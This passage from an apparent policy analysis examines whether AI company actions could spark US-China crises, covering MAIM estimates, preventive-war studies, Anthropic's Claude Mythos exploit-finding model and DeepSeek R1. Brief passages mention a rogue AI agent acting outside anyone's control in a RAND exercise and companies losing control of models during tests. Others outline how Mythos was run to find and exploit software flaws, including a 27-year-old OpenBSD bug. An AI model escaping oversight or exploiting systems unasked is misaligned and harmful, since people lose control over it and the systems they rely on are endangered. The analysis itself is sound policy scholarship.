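Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and assigns a number to each. He assumes the United States is ahead but notes that the roles could be reversed.

He puts the probability at about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Automated research could speed up further research and produce a decisive military lead, and China probably watches American companies closely enough to anticipate this. However, disabling every Chinese nuclear weapon might be difficult even with superintelligence, and many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

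If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a chance of about 60% that it would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months. The survival of the state is a strong motive, but fear of retaliation, the lack of a clear moment to act, and hope of catching up make sabotage less likely. He also assigns 60% to the last premise, that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He argues that Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, but that hawks could prevail and Washington might dismiss Chinese threats as a bluff.

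Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. His numbers imply a higher chance of a crisis. His first two premises alone give a 42% chance of damaging Chinese sabotage, including the roughly 17% of all cases in which the sabotage happens and the United States does not back down. These figures are one researcher's judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

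Delaney treats the United States as a single actor, though he grants that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. He defends this simplification by arguing that the US government would probably take charge once China began to attack. That is plausible for the later stages of a crisis, but it fits the beginning less well, when companies are deciding what to build and announce and China is trying to work out what those decisions mean.

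Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They found it relatively more likely that a state would attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to stop a rival from gaining one. By that reasoning, an American government that believed it was ahead might be tempted to attack a Chinese developer that was catching up.

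According to a later version of the analysis, which Clark (2025) quotes at length in *Import AI 430*, such attacks depend on four things: the expected shift in power, how well preventive strategies would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that has fallen behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever adopts it first.

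Attacks on this scale would also be hard to carry out. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations showed similar caution when they considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. China could now retaliate with nuclear weapons.

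*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it. But it warns that leaders might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in 1962, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. There is also a precedent for attacking commercial data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although this was during an existing conflict with the United States.

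The sceptics make a good case that preventive war is unlikely. Their arguments apply less to a crisis, which requires only that leaders expect hostilities. A cyberattack on a company's data centre, or the threat of one, could be enough.

### The home government's reply

The US government could respond to sabotage of an American company with a private warning, an offer to talk, or retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That may deter a rival from sabotage, but it also makes sabotage more dangerous if officials in Washington take it for the start of a larger attack.

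Game theory gives one reason to expect a hostile exchange. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who each choose how to treat the other's AI programme. When they play only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. Real governments expect to deal with each other again, which should favour restraint. But leaders who think the race will soon have a permanent winner have less reason to care about later rounds.

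Simulations with human players suggest that officials' advice in a crisis depends heavily on how much time they think they have. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as senior officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which they must respond to the development of an AGI. How much time the players thought they had depended in turn on what they took "AGI" to mean. Those who believed that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive measures, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual deliberative procedures. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers had used similar deliberation to move away from an immediate air strike on Cuba.

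TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a different kind of escalation in a game called Intelligence Rising, played in Paris by twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator supplied that consequence, the session is better evidence of how people behave under pressure than of what China would do. The same caution applies to RAND's exercises, whose designers decided what the players knew and what had already gone wrong.

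*Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes another RAND scenario, which they ran four times. It begins with a major cyberattack that may be the work of a rogue AI agent, a system acting outside anyone's control. Many players thought the United States lacked the means to deal with it, and that an agent that had already spread widely might be almost impossible to stop. They wanted to find out quickly who or what was behind the attack, because the right response depended on the answer.

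## Do rival governments see AI companies as independent?

When a known company launches an AI model or loses control of one, a rival government knows which company is responsible but still has to decide whether the company was acting for its home government. The rival could conclude that the home government directs the company. It could also accept that the company acted alone and still count the technology as part of the state's power, because the home government can buy it or take it over later. If the home government denies directing the company, that addresses only the first concern.

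In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their proposals are mostly for the US government, although companies build the technology. They argue that the government's promises would still matter because it might buy the capabilities it wants or become more closely entwined with the companies. They add that adversaries might believe the government and the companies are closely linked even if their links are loose.

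This last point is a claim about what could happen, and Patell and Guest support it with a single case, the Chinese military's reaction to a program that plays Go. But an adversary looking for links between AI companies and the US government would find real ones. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told National Security Council members that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition.

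### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, developed the Go program AlphaGo. It defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017, the latter at an event in Wuzhen, China. The organisers presented the Wuzhen event as a chance to explore the mysteries of the game, according to Lawfare, but people saw it as a battle between man and machine. Within weeks of Lee's defeat, Chinese military scholars held a workshop on what the match meant for command and decision-making in war.

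In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao tried to measure how the release of DeepMind's AlphaGo affected Chinese military publications on AI. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method, which combines cases the event did not affect, weighted so that together they follow the same path as the affected case before the event. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in publications on military AI by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and called it a "Sputnik moment" for China. Xiao also concluded from the reasoning in the publications that Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao writes that they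 viewed private firms' capabilities as "an extension of state capabilities".

The finding is fairly persuasive because both the timing and the content of the publications suggest that AlphaGo caused the increase. But the estimate depends on the quality of the comparison cases, and the PLA had other reasons to study American AI. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, mentions that some observers date the competition to about 2014, when the United States adopted a strategy of using superior technology to offset Chinese and Russian military gains. If this strategy raised Chinese interest in AI more than in the comparison subjects, it may explain some of the increase after 2016.

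Military researchers also would not decide how their government responds in a crisis. Their publications show that they thought a company's success revealed something about American power, even when its laboratory was in London. The publications are not evidence that anyone in Beijing believed Washington had ordered DeepMind to build AlphaGo. Xiao measured a research effort that lasted years, and neither side expected it to lead to fighting.

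### How Washington reads Chinese companies

American officials have similar doubts about Chinese companies, and more of the evidence is public. Their main concern is military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of integrating the civilian and defence economies. Chinese leaders had pursued this integration for decades before Xi Jinping made it a priority. Officials in the first Trump administration began to cite the policy as a reason to distrust Chinese technology firms.

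Kot's thesis explains why such a policy alarms foreigners. A government that sees a rival acquire a technology with civilian and military uses has to guess which use the rival intends. It can judge partly from the technology and partly from the rival's political economy. Guessing is harder if private firms are subordinate to the state, and harder still if the civilian and military industries are closely connected. Since the 1990s the United States had approved exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help China's military. As American officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the October 2022 controls on advanced chips.

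Kot warns that the argument rests on a single case and risks a false contrast between a free-market America and a state-capitalist China. Some analysts also explained the controls differently. They thought the economic cost was out of proportion to the military concerns, and that Washington really wanted to hold back China's economy. If so, American officials may have feared a strong Chinese economy whether or not they could tell its civilian firms from its military ones.

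Chinese procurement records partly support the American view. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined which organisations supply the PLA with AI. Nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, and these firms had won 764 contracts. A lack of state shareholders is therefore weak evidence that a firm does not work for the Chinese military. But these firms averaged only about three contracts each, and the traditional defence institutions were still among the top suppliers, so the civilian sector has not replaced the older defence industry.

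A contract does not prove that the Communist Party directs a company's decisions. RAND describes a Party-state that increasingly acts as an investor and coordinator, using guidance funds, targeted credit, tax incentives and procurement mandates. These tools work through markets, though under tighter political direction than before. They give the Party considerable influence over which industries grow, but a company in a favoured industry may still choose when to release a model and what to say about it. An American official who treated each release as a decision by Beijing would be going beyond this evidence. A Chinese official who treated contracts as proof of state control could draw the same conclusion about the United States, where four leading AI companies have Pentagon awards.

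American statements do not always distinguish Chinese AI companies from the Chinese state. In April 2026, the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale" (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). In September, three American security agencies made a similar complaint but blamed Chinese AI developers.

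### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted the AI industry to slow down for safety, and said a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling, measures he believed could significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026).

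The essay by Anthropic's chief executive is a useful test of whether Beijing treats a chief executive's words as national policy, because President Donald Trump openly disagreed with it. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reported that Trump first played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and that the next day he called such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

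China's official reply was mild. Asked about the essay at a regular press conference that Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the published remarks, he did not accuse the US government of being behind the essay or demand that it disown Amodei. He had been sharper in April, when the White House made the accusation of theft, expressing firm opposition and urging the United States by name to respect the facts and abandon its bias.

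The contrast suggests that the ministry distinguishes between companies and governments, at least in public. This is weak evidence, because governments tend to deny an accusation of theft more strongly than they respond to an essay, whoever the accuser is. Beijing also had a reason to avoid a quarrel, since Trump and Xi planned to meet on 24 September and were expected to discuss AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay, but ABC News links that ministry's remarks to the American agencies' complaint about Chinese developers. The head of China's security ministry published an article on AI that weekend too, though it was not presented as a reply to Amodei.

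The Global Times, a state-run newspaper known for its nationalism, was much harsher. Its editorial of 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at containing China. The newspaper does not speak for the foreign ministry, and its own coverage offered different explanations of Amodei's motives. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published early the next day, an expert attributed the proposals to commercial interests and fear of competition, which is how one would explain the behaviour of an independent company.

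Two days later the newspaper covered the disagreement between Washington and the AI companies. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it carried on. None of the experts claimed that Washington had told Amodei what to write, and they thought the companies and the government did not need to coordinate because they already wanted the same thing.

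Anthropic has given rival governments some reason to doubt its independence. In December 2025 its representative, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper on American and Chinese leadership in AI which, according to ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, recommended stronger efforts to keep export-controlled chips from Chinese laboratories. A company can hold these opinions sincerely and without instruction from Washington, but they make it harder for foreign readers to distinguish its policy from the government's.

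### How much should a denial count?

Bayes' rule shows how a rival government ought to revise its suspicions. The odds that the state directs a company, after some new piece of evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the state directs the company ÷ chance of the evidence if the company is independent).

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 30% chance that the home government directs the company, which is odds of 3 to 7. The company then does something alarming that the rival considers twice as likely from a directed company as from an independent one. The odds double to 6 to 7, so the rival's estimate rises to about 46%. The table shows how three events would change that 46%. All the numbers are illustrative.

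| What happens next | Chance if the state directs the company | Chance if the company is independent | Belief in state direction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government denies involvement | 90% | 95% | 45% |
| The government and the company argue in public | 40% | 50% | 41% |
| The government and the company clash in public at real cost to both | 5% | 20% | 18% |

The denial barely matters, because a guilty government would issue one almost as readily as an innocent one. A public argument is a little more informative, but the government and the company could easily stage one. Qi's experts gave the public disagreement between American officials and AI companies about that much weight or less. The damaging clash has a large effect because it is four times as likely if the company is independent as if it is not.

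The rival's initial belief also matters. A rival that started out 70% confident that the state was directing the company would be 82% confident after the alarming act, and the same damaging clash would lower that only to 54%. A very suspicious government could therefore reason correctly from good evidence and still think the company was probably following orders.

Anthropic and the US government clashed in early 2026 over the company's refusal to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February the administration ordered all government agencies to stop using Claude, with six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company lost government business, and the government gave up a model it had been using on classified networks.

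Chinese scholars have noticed the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use, which *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026) described as a divergence. But a commentary from Fudan University discussed the dispute alongside Western press reports that American forces had used Claude in operations against Venezuela and Iran. A Chinese reader could conclude from the dispute that Anthropic makes its own decisions, and from the reported operations that its technology is used in war anyway.

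### What makes a disavowal believable

A gesture can require a large sacrifice and still fail to convince an adversary. Patell and Guest show this with a model in which an adversary must decide whether to start a preventive conflict without knowing if the United States is aggressive or restrained. Suppose that the United States would lose 30 in the conflict, and that the chance to dominate the adversary is worth 50 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 30 to make a gesture that prevented the conflict, while an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 80, because it would avoid the conflict and get to dominate later. The aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that the restrained one would.

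The same reasoning applies to a staged quarrel with a company. A government that secretly directed the company would have the most to hide, and might sacrifice the most to hide it. A rival should therefore look for a sacrifice that mainly hurts a government with something to hide. Giving up the company's model is a fairly good example, since it hurts a government more if it was relying on the model for secret plans. But the February 2026 order was a limited sacrifice, because three other companies with Pentagon awards could offer their own models.

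Patell and Guest also consider promises that carry a penalty for the government only if it breaks them. These can reassure an adversary if the penalty is greater than the gain from breaking them. After a company has alarmed a rival, the home government could announce an investigation, invite the rival to check its findings, and name the penalties the company will face. The rival would then know if the government dropped the matter. Britain tried Jameson after his raid on the Transvaal, but his short sentence gave the Boers little reason to trust London.

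An investigation takes months, however, and a crisis may last only days, so a rival will have to judge a denial mostly by what it already knows about the government and the company. A record of real disputes between them or of penalties the government enforced would help, but neither can be produced after a crisis has begun.

A restrained government may also become aggressive or be replaced by an aggressive one, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In their model, an adversary that would lose 30 from preventive conflict and 100 from being dominated should hold back from that conflict only while it puts the chance of such a change at 30% or less. Even if a government convincingly disavowed one company's act, this risk would remain, because a later president could still buy the company's technology or take control of it.

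Military contracts make this worry more immediate. Suppose the rival in the example has lowered its estimate of the probability that the state directs the company to 18% after a damaging clash, and then learns that the company has signed a new contract with the armed forces. If it thinks such a contract is twice as likely when the state directs the company, its estimate returns to its original 30%. The contract would show that the armed forces were paying for the company's technology, though not that the government ordered the alarming act. Denying responsibility for the act would not address the military's use of the company as a supplier.

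## How did China respond to Anthropic's Claude Mythos?

Less than six weeks after the Trump administration told government agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld it from the public and shared it with selected organisations, none of them Chinese. China's government could therefore neither test nor obtain a model with obvious military uses, made by a company in open dispute with Washington.

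### The announcement

Fortune reported in March 2026 that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos and thought it posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

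*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project spread to 15 countries but included no Chinese institutions, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The exclusion was consistent with Anthropic's 2025 decision to block Chinese-controlled companies from its services on national security grounds. In the April announcement, Anthropic listed China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

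At first, Anthropic, a private company, decided to keep the model from China. It became harder to believe that this was only the company's decision after 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its newest models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to fears about China.

US officials knew something about Mythos before 7 April, but it is unclear how much. Anthropic wrote that it had been in "ongoing discussions" with them about what the model could do in attack and defence. It did not say when these discussions began, which agencies took part, or whether anyone in government had approved its plans. The officials may not have helped plan the announcement, but a suspicious official in Beijing could not have ruled that out. No public account describes the US warning China before the announcement.

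### What the model could do

A hacker needs a flaw in a program and an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to crash or take control of the program. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model's ability to find flaws and write exploits. Anthropic placed a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

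The oldest flaw they found had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that another computer has not yet confirmed receiving. An attacker could send a confirmation with a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed and OpenBSD treated the number as both before and after the data on its list. The system would then delete the only entry, try to attach a new entry to it, and crash. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

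Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, so outside tests matter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The table compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

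| Test | Tester | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | Carlini and colleagues | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Full control of fully patched open-source programs | Carlini and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | AISI | 16 | 22 |

AISI subsequently reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

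Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, largely supports Anthropic's claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of that trend.

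The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Twenty-one prominent organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. However, Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

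The danger to China was real, but smaller than the most dramatic descriptions suggested. Much of the world runs on the same software, so a repair to Linux protects Chinese servers too. In April, though, Carlini and colleagues wrote that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Mythos could also write exploits for known flaws, which endangers anyone who is slow to install updates. Project Glasswing also had no partner to check software used only in China.

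### Reactions in China

Chinese researchers follow Anthropic closely even though Claude is officially unavailable in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions. Some of the strongest language came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, who called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in June. He said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster, according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. That is a much larger gain than Epoch AI could confirm.

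Zhou's main argument was about what he called "one-way transparency". Quartz (2026) reported that he feared Americans could search Chinese systems for weaknesses at will while China could not do the same to American systems. This is a coherent strategic worry, but Zhou also had a commercial interest in raising it. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) notes that he promoted his company's product in the same speech.

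DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion from outside investors after Anthropic announced Mythos. It had previously relied entirely on the personal wealth of its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Three people familiar with Liang's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa, reporters at The Information, that Mythos had prompted the decision to raise outside money. Anthropic's attempt to limit the spread of a dangerous capability thus seems to have contributed to a Chinese competitor's decision to spend more.

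Scholars mostly used the moment to argue for cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article, summarises what several of them published around the Beijing summit between Trump and Xi in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed ways for the two countries to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University observed that the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. She added that China would not accept safety rules that the United States drew up alone. Both scholars were commenting on the wider rivalry and said little about how dangerous they thought Mythos was.

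The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked research institute, did cite Mythos in an essay on 13 May, as an example of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing and why managing the risks had become a global issue. The institute warned about loss of control over AI and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective rules. It presented Mythos as a danger to both countries, whereas Zhou saw it as an American weapon.

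Chinese officials said little in public at first. In August, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that officials feared the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China normal access. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) and The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* repeat the concern about an offensive weapon without independently confirming it. The Standard reported that Beijing had no immediate plans to act against American AI companies but was preparing countermeasures, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese ones.

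The public tone hardened at the end of the month. On 30 August Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The post accused Claude of covert monitoring and demanded that, before any substantive talks, Washington prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also complained that the United States wanted China to accept an order "partly defined by American companies". The post treated Anthropic as influential in its own right, but still expected the US government to answer for the company.

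### Chen Yixin's article

The most senior public reaction came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's intelligence service and secret police. In an article published on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, Chen listed six risks from AI. The first was to political security, because hostile groups could use AI to produce rumours cheaply and in large numbers. The second was a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber conflict, and here he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

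*China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) includes a translation of the passage. Chen wrote that the two models marked a point at which AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malware, and easier to turn both into weapons. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure.

Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own cyber operations. He attributed the new abilities to "some countries and organizations", which leaves open whether he was more worried about the companies, the US government or someone else who might get hold of the models.

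Chen's warning also resembled those from Western governments. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, had warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Martin adds that reports of flaws had since reached record levels, but that nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The Associated Press quotes Chen's call for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". He was proposing better domestic defences, and much of his proposal could also apply to the risks from a Chinese model.

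### Was it a crisis?

Chinese leaders probably saw a threat to something they valued. The security minister deliberately named two foreign products in an official journal, and the infrastructure he had in mind is essential to the state. It is less clear that the leaders saw the threat as grave in April, because the reports of private anxiety date from August and the minister's article from September.

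There is little sign that Chinese officials thought they were running out of time to respond. Anthropic had warned that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, which gave everyone a reason to repair software quickly, but it gave no date after which China could no longer respond. Chen published his article more than five months after the announcement. By comparison, Kennedy had days to respond in 1962, and the Russian officers who tracked the Norwegian rocket had minutes.

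The episode falls short of an interstate crisis because it involved no expectation of hostilities. Beijing was drafting economic countermeasures, which it intended as a reply to American action against Chinese companies. According to The Standard, it also wanted a fairly friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September.

Anthropic's handling of the model may have helped avoid a crisis. The company told software developers about the flaws it found, so the announcement looked at least partly defensive, and the flaws threatened American banks and power grids as well as Chinese ones. An attack on Anthropic would also have come too late to prevent the advance, because the model was already built and dozens of organisations were using it. A rival might see more reason to attack an unfinished project.

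### Did Mythos bring about the talks?

The most visible result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, reached in Beijing less than six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had held no formal talks on the subject since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

The US and Chinese governments were already in contact about AI before Trump and Xi met. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story, reports that US officials described quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel, which they said were prompted by alarm over Mythos in both capitals. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that White House officials acknowledged that systems like Mythos made a "channel of communication" with China essential. A person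 briefed on China's approach said Beijing had proposed a dialogue led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice finance minister, Liao Min. None of these accounts establishes which government approached the other first, or whether either asked the other for an explanation of Mythos.

China has publicly confirmed little about possible AI talks with the United States. When a reporter asked about them on 7 May, the foreign ministry replied that it had no information, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. China's official announcement after the summit gave no details of what the dialogue would cover.

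MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement the "turning point" for restarting talks, but they were not neutral observers. A week before the leaders met, they had used Mythos to argue for such a dialogue in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026). The statements from American officials are better evidence because these officials knew about the preparations, but an official may find it easier to attribute the talks to a dramatic new danger than to admit that an earlier policy was mistaken.

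There are also other explanations. Governments need results to announce at a summit, and AI would probably have come up at this one without Mythos, because the two countries were already arguing about chip exports and the alleged theft of American AI technology. Influential Chinese figures had wanted talks since before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

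The US position seems to have changed more than China's. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it had not seemed particularly interested. In May he said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". If he is right, Mythos mattered more because it convinced the US government to take up an idea that people in China already supported than because it frightened Beijing into negotiating.

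On this reading, the announcement probably brought the talks forward and gave them a more urgent purpose, though they might have happened without it. Chinese fears persisted. At the end of August the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue, and two weeks later Chen named Mythos as a danger. The timing was also fortunate, because Trump was due in Beijing five weeks after the announcement and Xi was due in the United States in September, which gave both governments reasons to contain their disagreements. If the announcement had come during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have had much less reason to be patient.

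## Which other acts of AI companies have strained relations between states?

Anthropic could decide who used Claude Mythos because it kept the model's weights on its own servers. Fifteen months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington by releasing a model's weights for anyone to download. Since then, AI companies have also accused Chinese hackers and competitors of wrongdoing, lost control of their own models during tests, and announced finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. None of this seems to have brought any government close to fighting.

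### Release: DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump began his second term. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through problems in many written steps before answering, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek gave foreign governments no notice, which is normal for a software company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with China's premier, Li Qiang, the same day, so Chinese leaders knew of the company. But there is no public evidence that they chose the release date or decided to make the model's weights public.

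The markets reacted a week later, on 27 January. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history. Investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models could be made so cheaply. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

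Trump called DeepSeek's R1 model a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he added that cheaper methods could be a good thing. The White House said the National Security Council was reviewing the security implications, and in April a House committee on competition with China called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. Italy blocked DeepSeek's chatbot, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government devices, mostly because of concerns about users' data. China's foreign ministry objected that other countries were applying the idea of national security too broadly and politicising trade.

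These bans affected DeepSeek's app but could do little to stop people from using its R1 model. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own computers without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it off. Even if DeepSeek had deleted R1 from its own pages, copies would have remained on other sites and private machines, along with new models people had made from it. DeepSeek published six smaller models trained on R1's answers, and the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 retrained to discuss subjects that China censors.

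Licence terms give a company little control over how others use a model whose weights it has released. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company could not recall the model.

In a crisis, a home government could not offer to withdraw an open-weight model as a concession, as Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but a rival would gain nothing by demanding it. Publication also let foreigners inspect the model that worried them. American engineers were running R1 within days and could see that it was roughly level with an American model already on sale. China could not inspect Mythos in this way, which may be one reason Chinese officials were still worried about it five months later.

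### Accusation: espionage and copying

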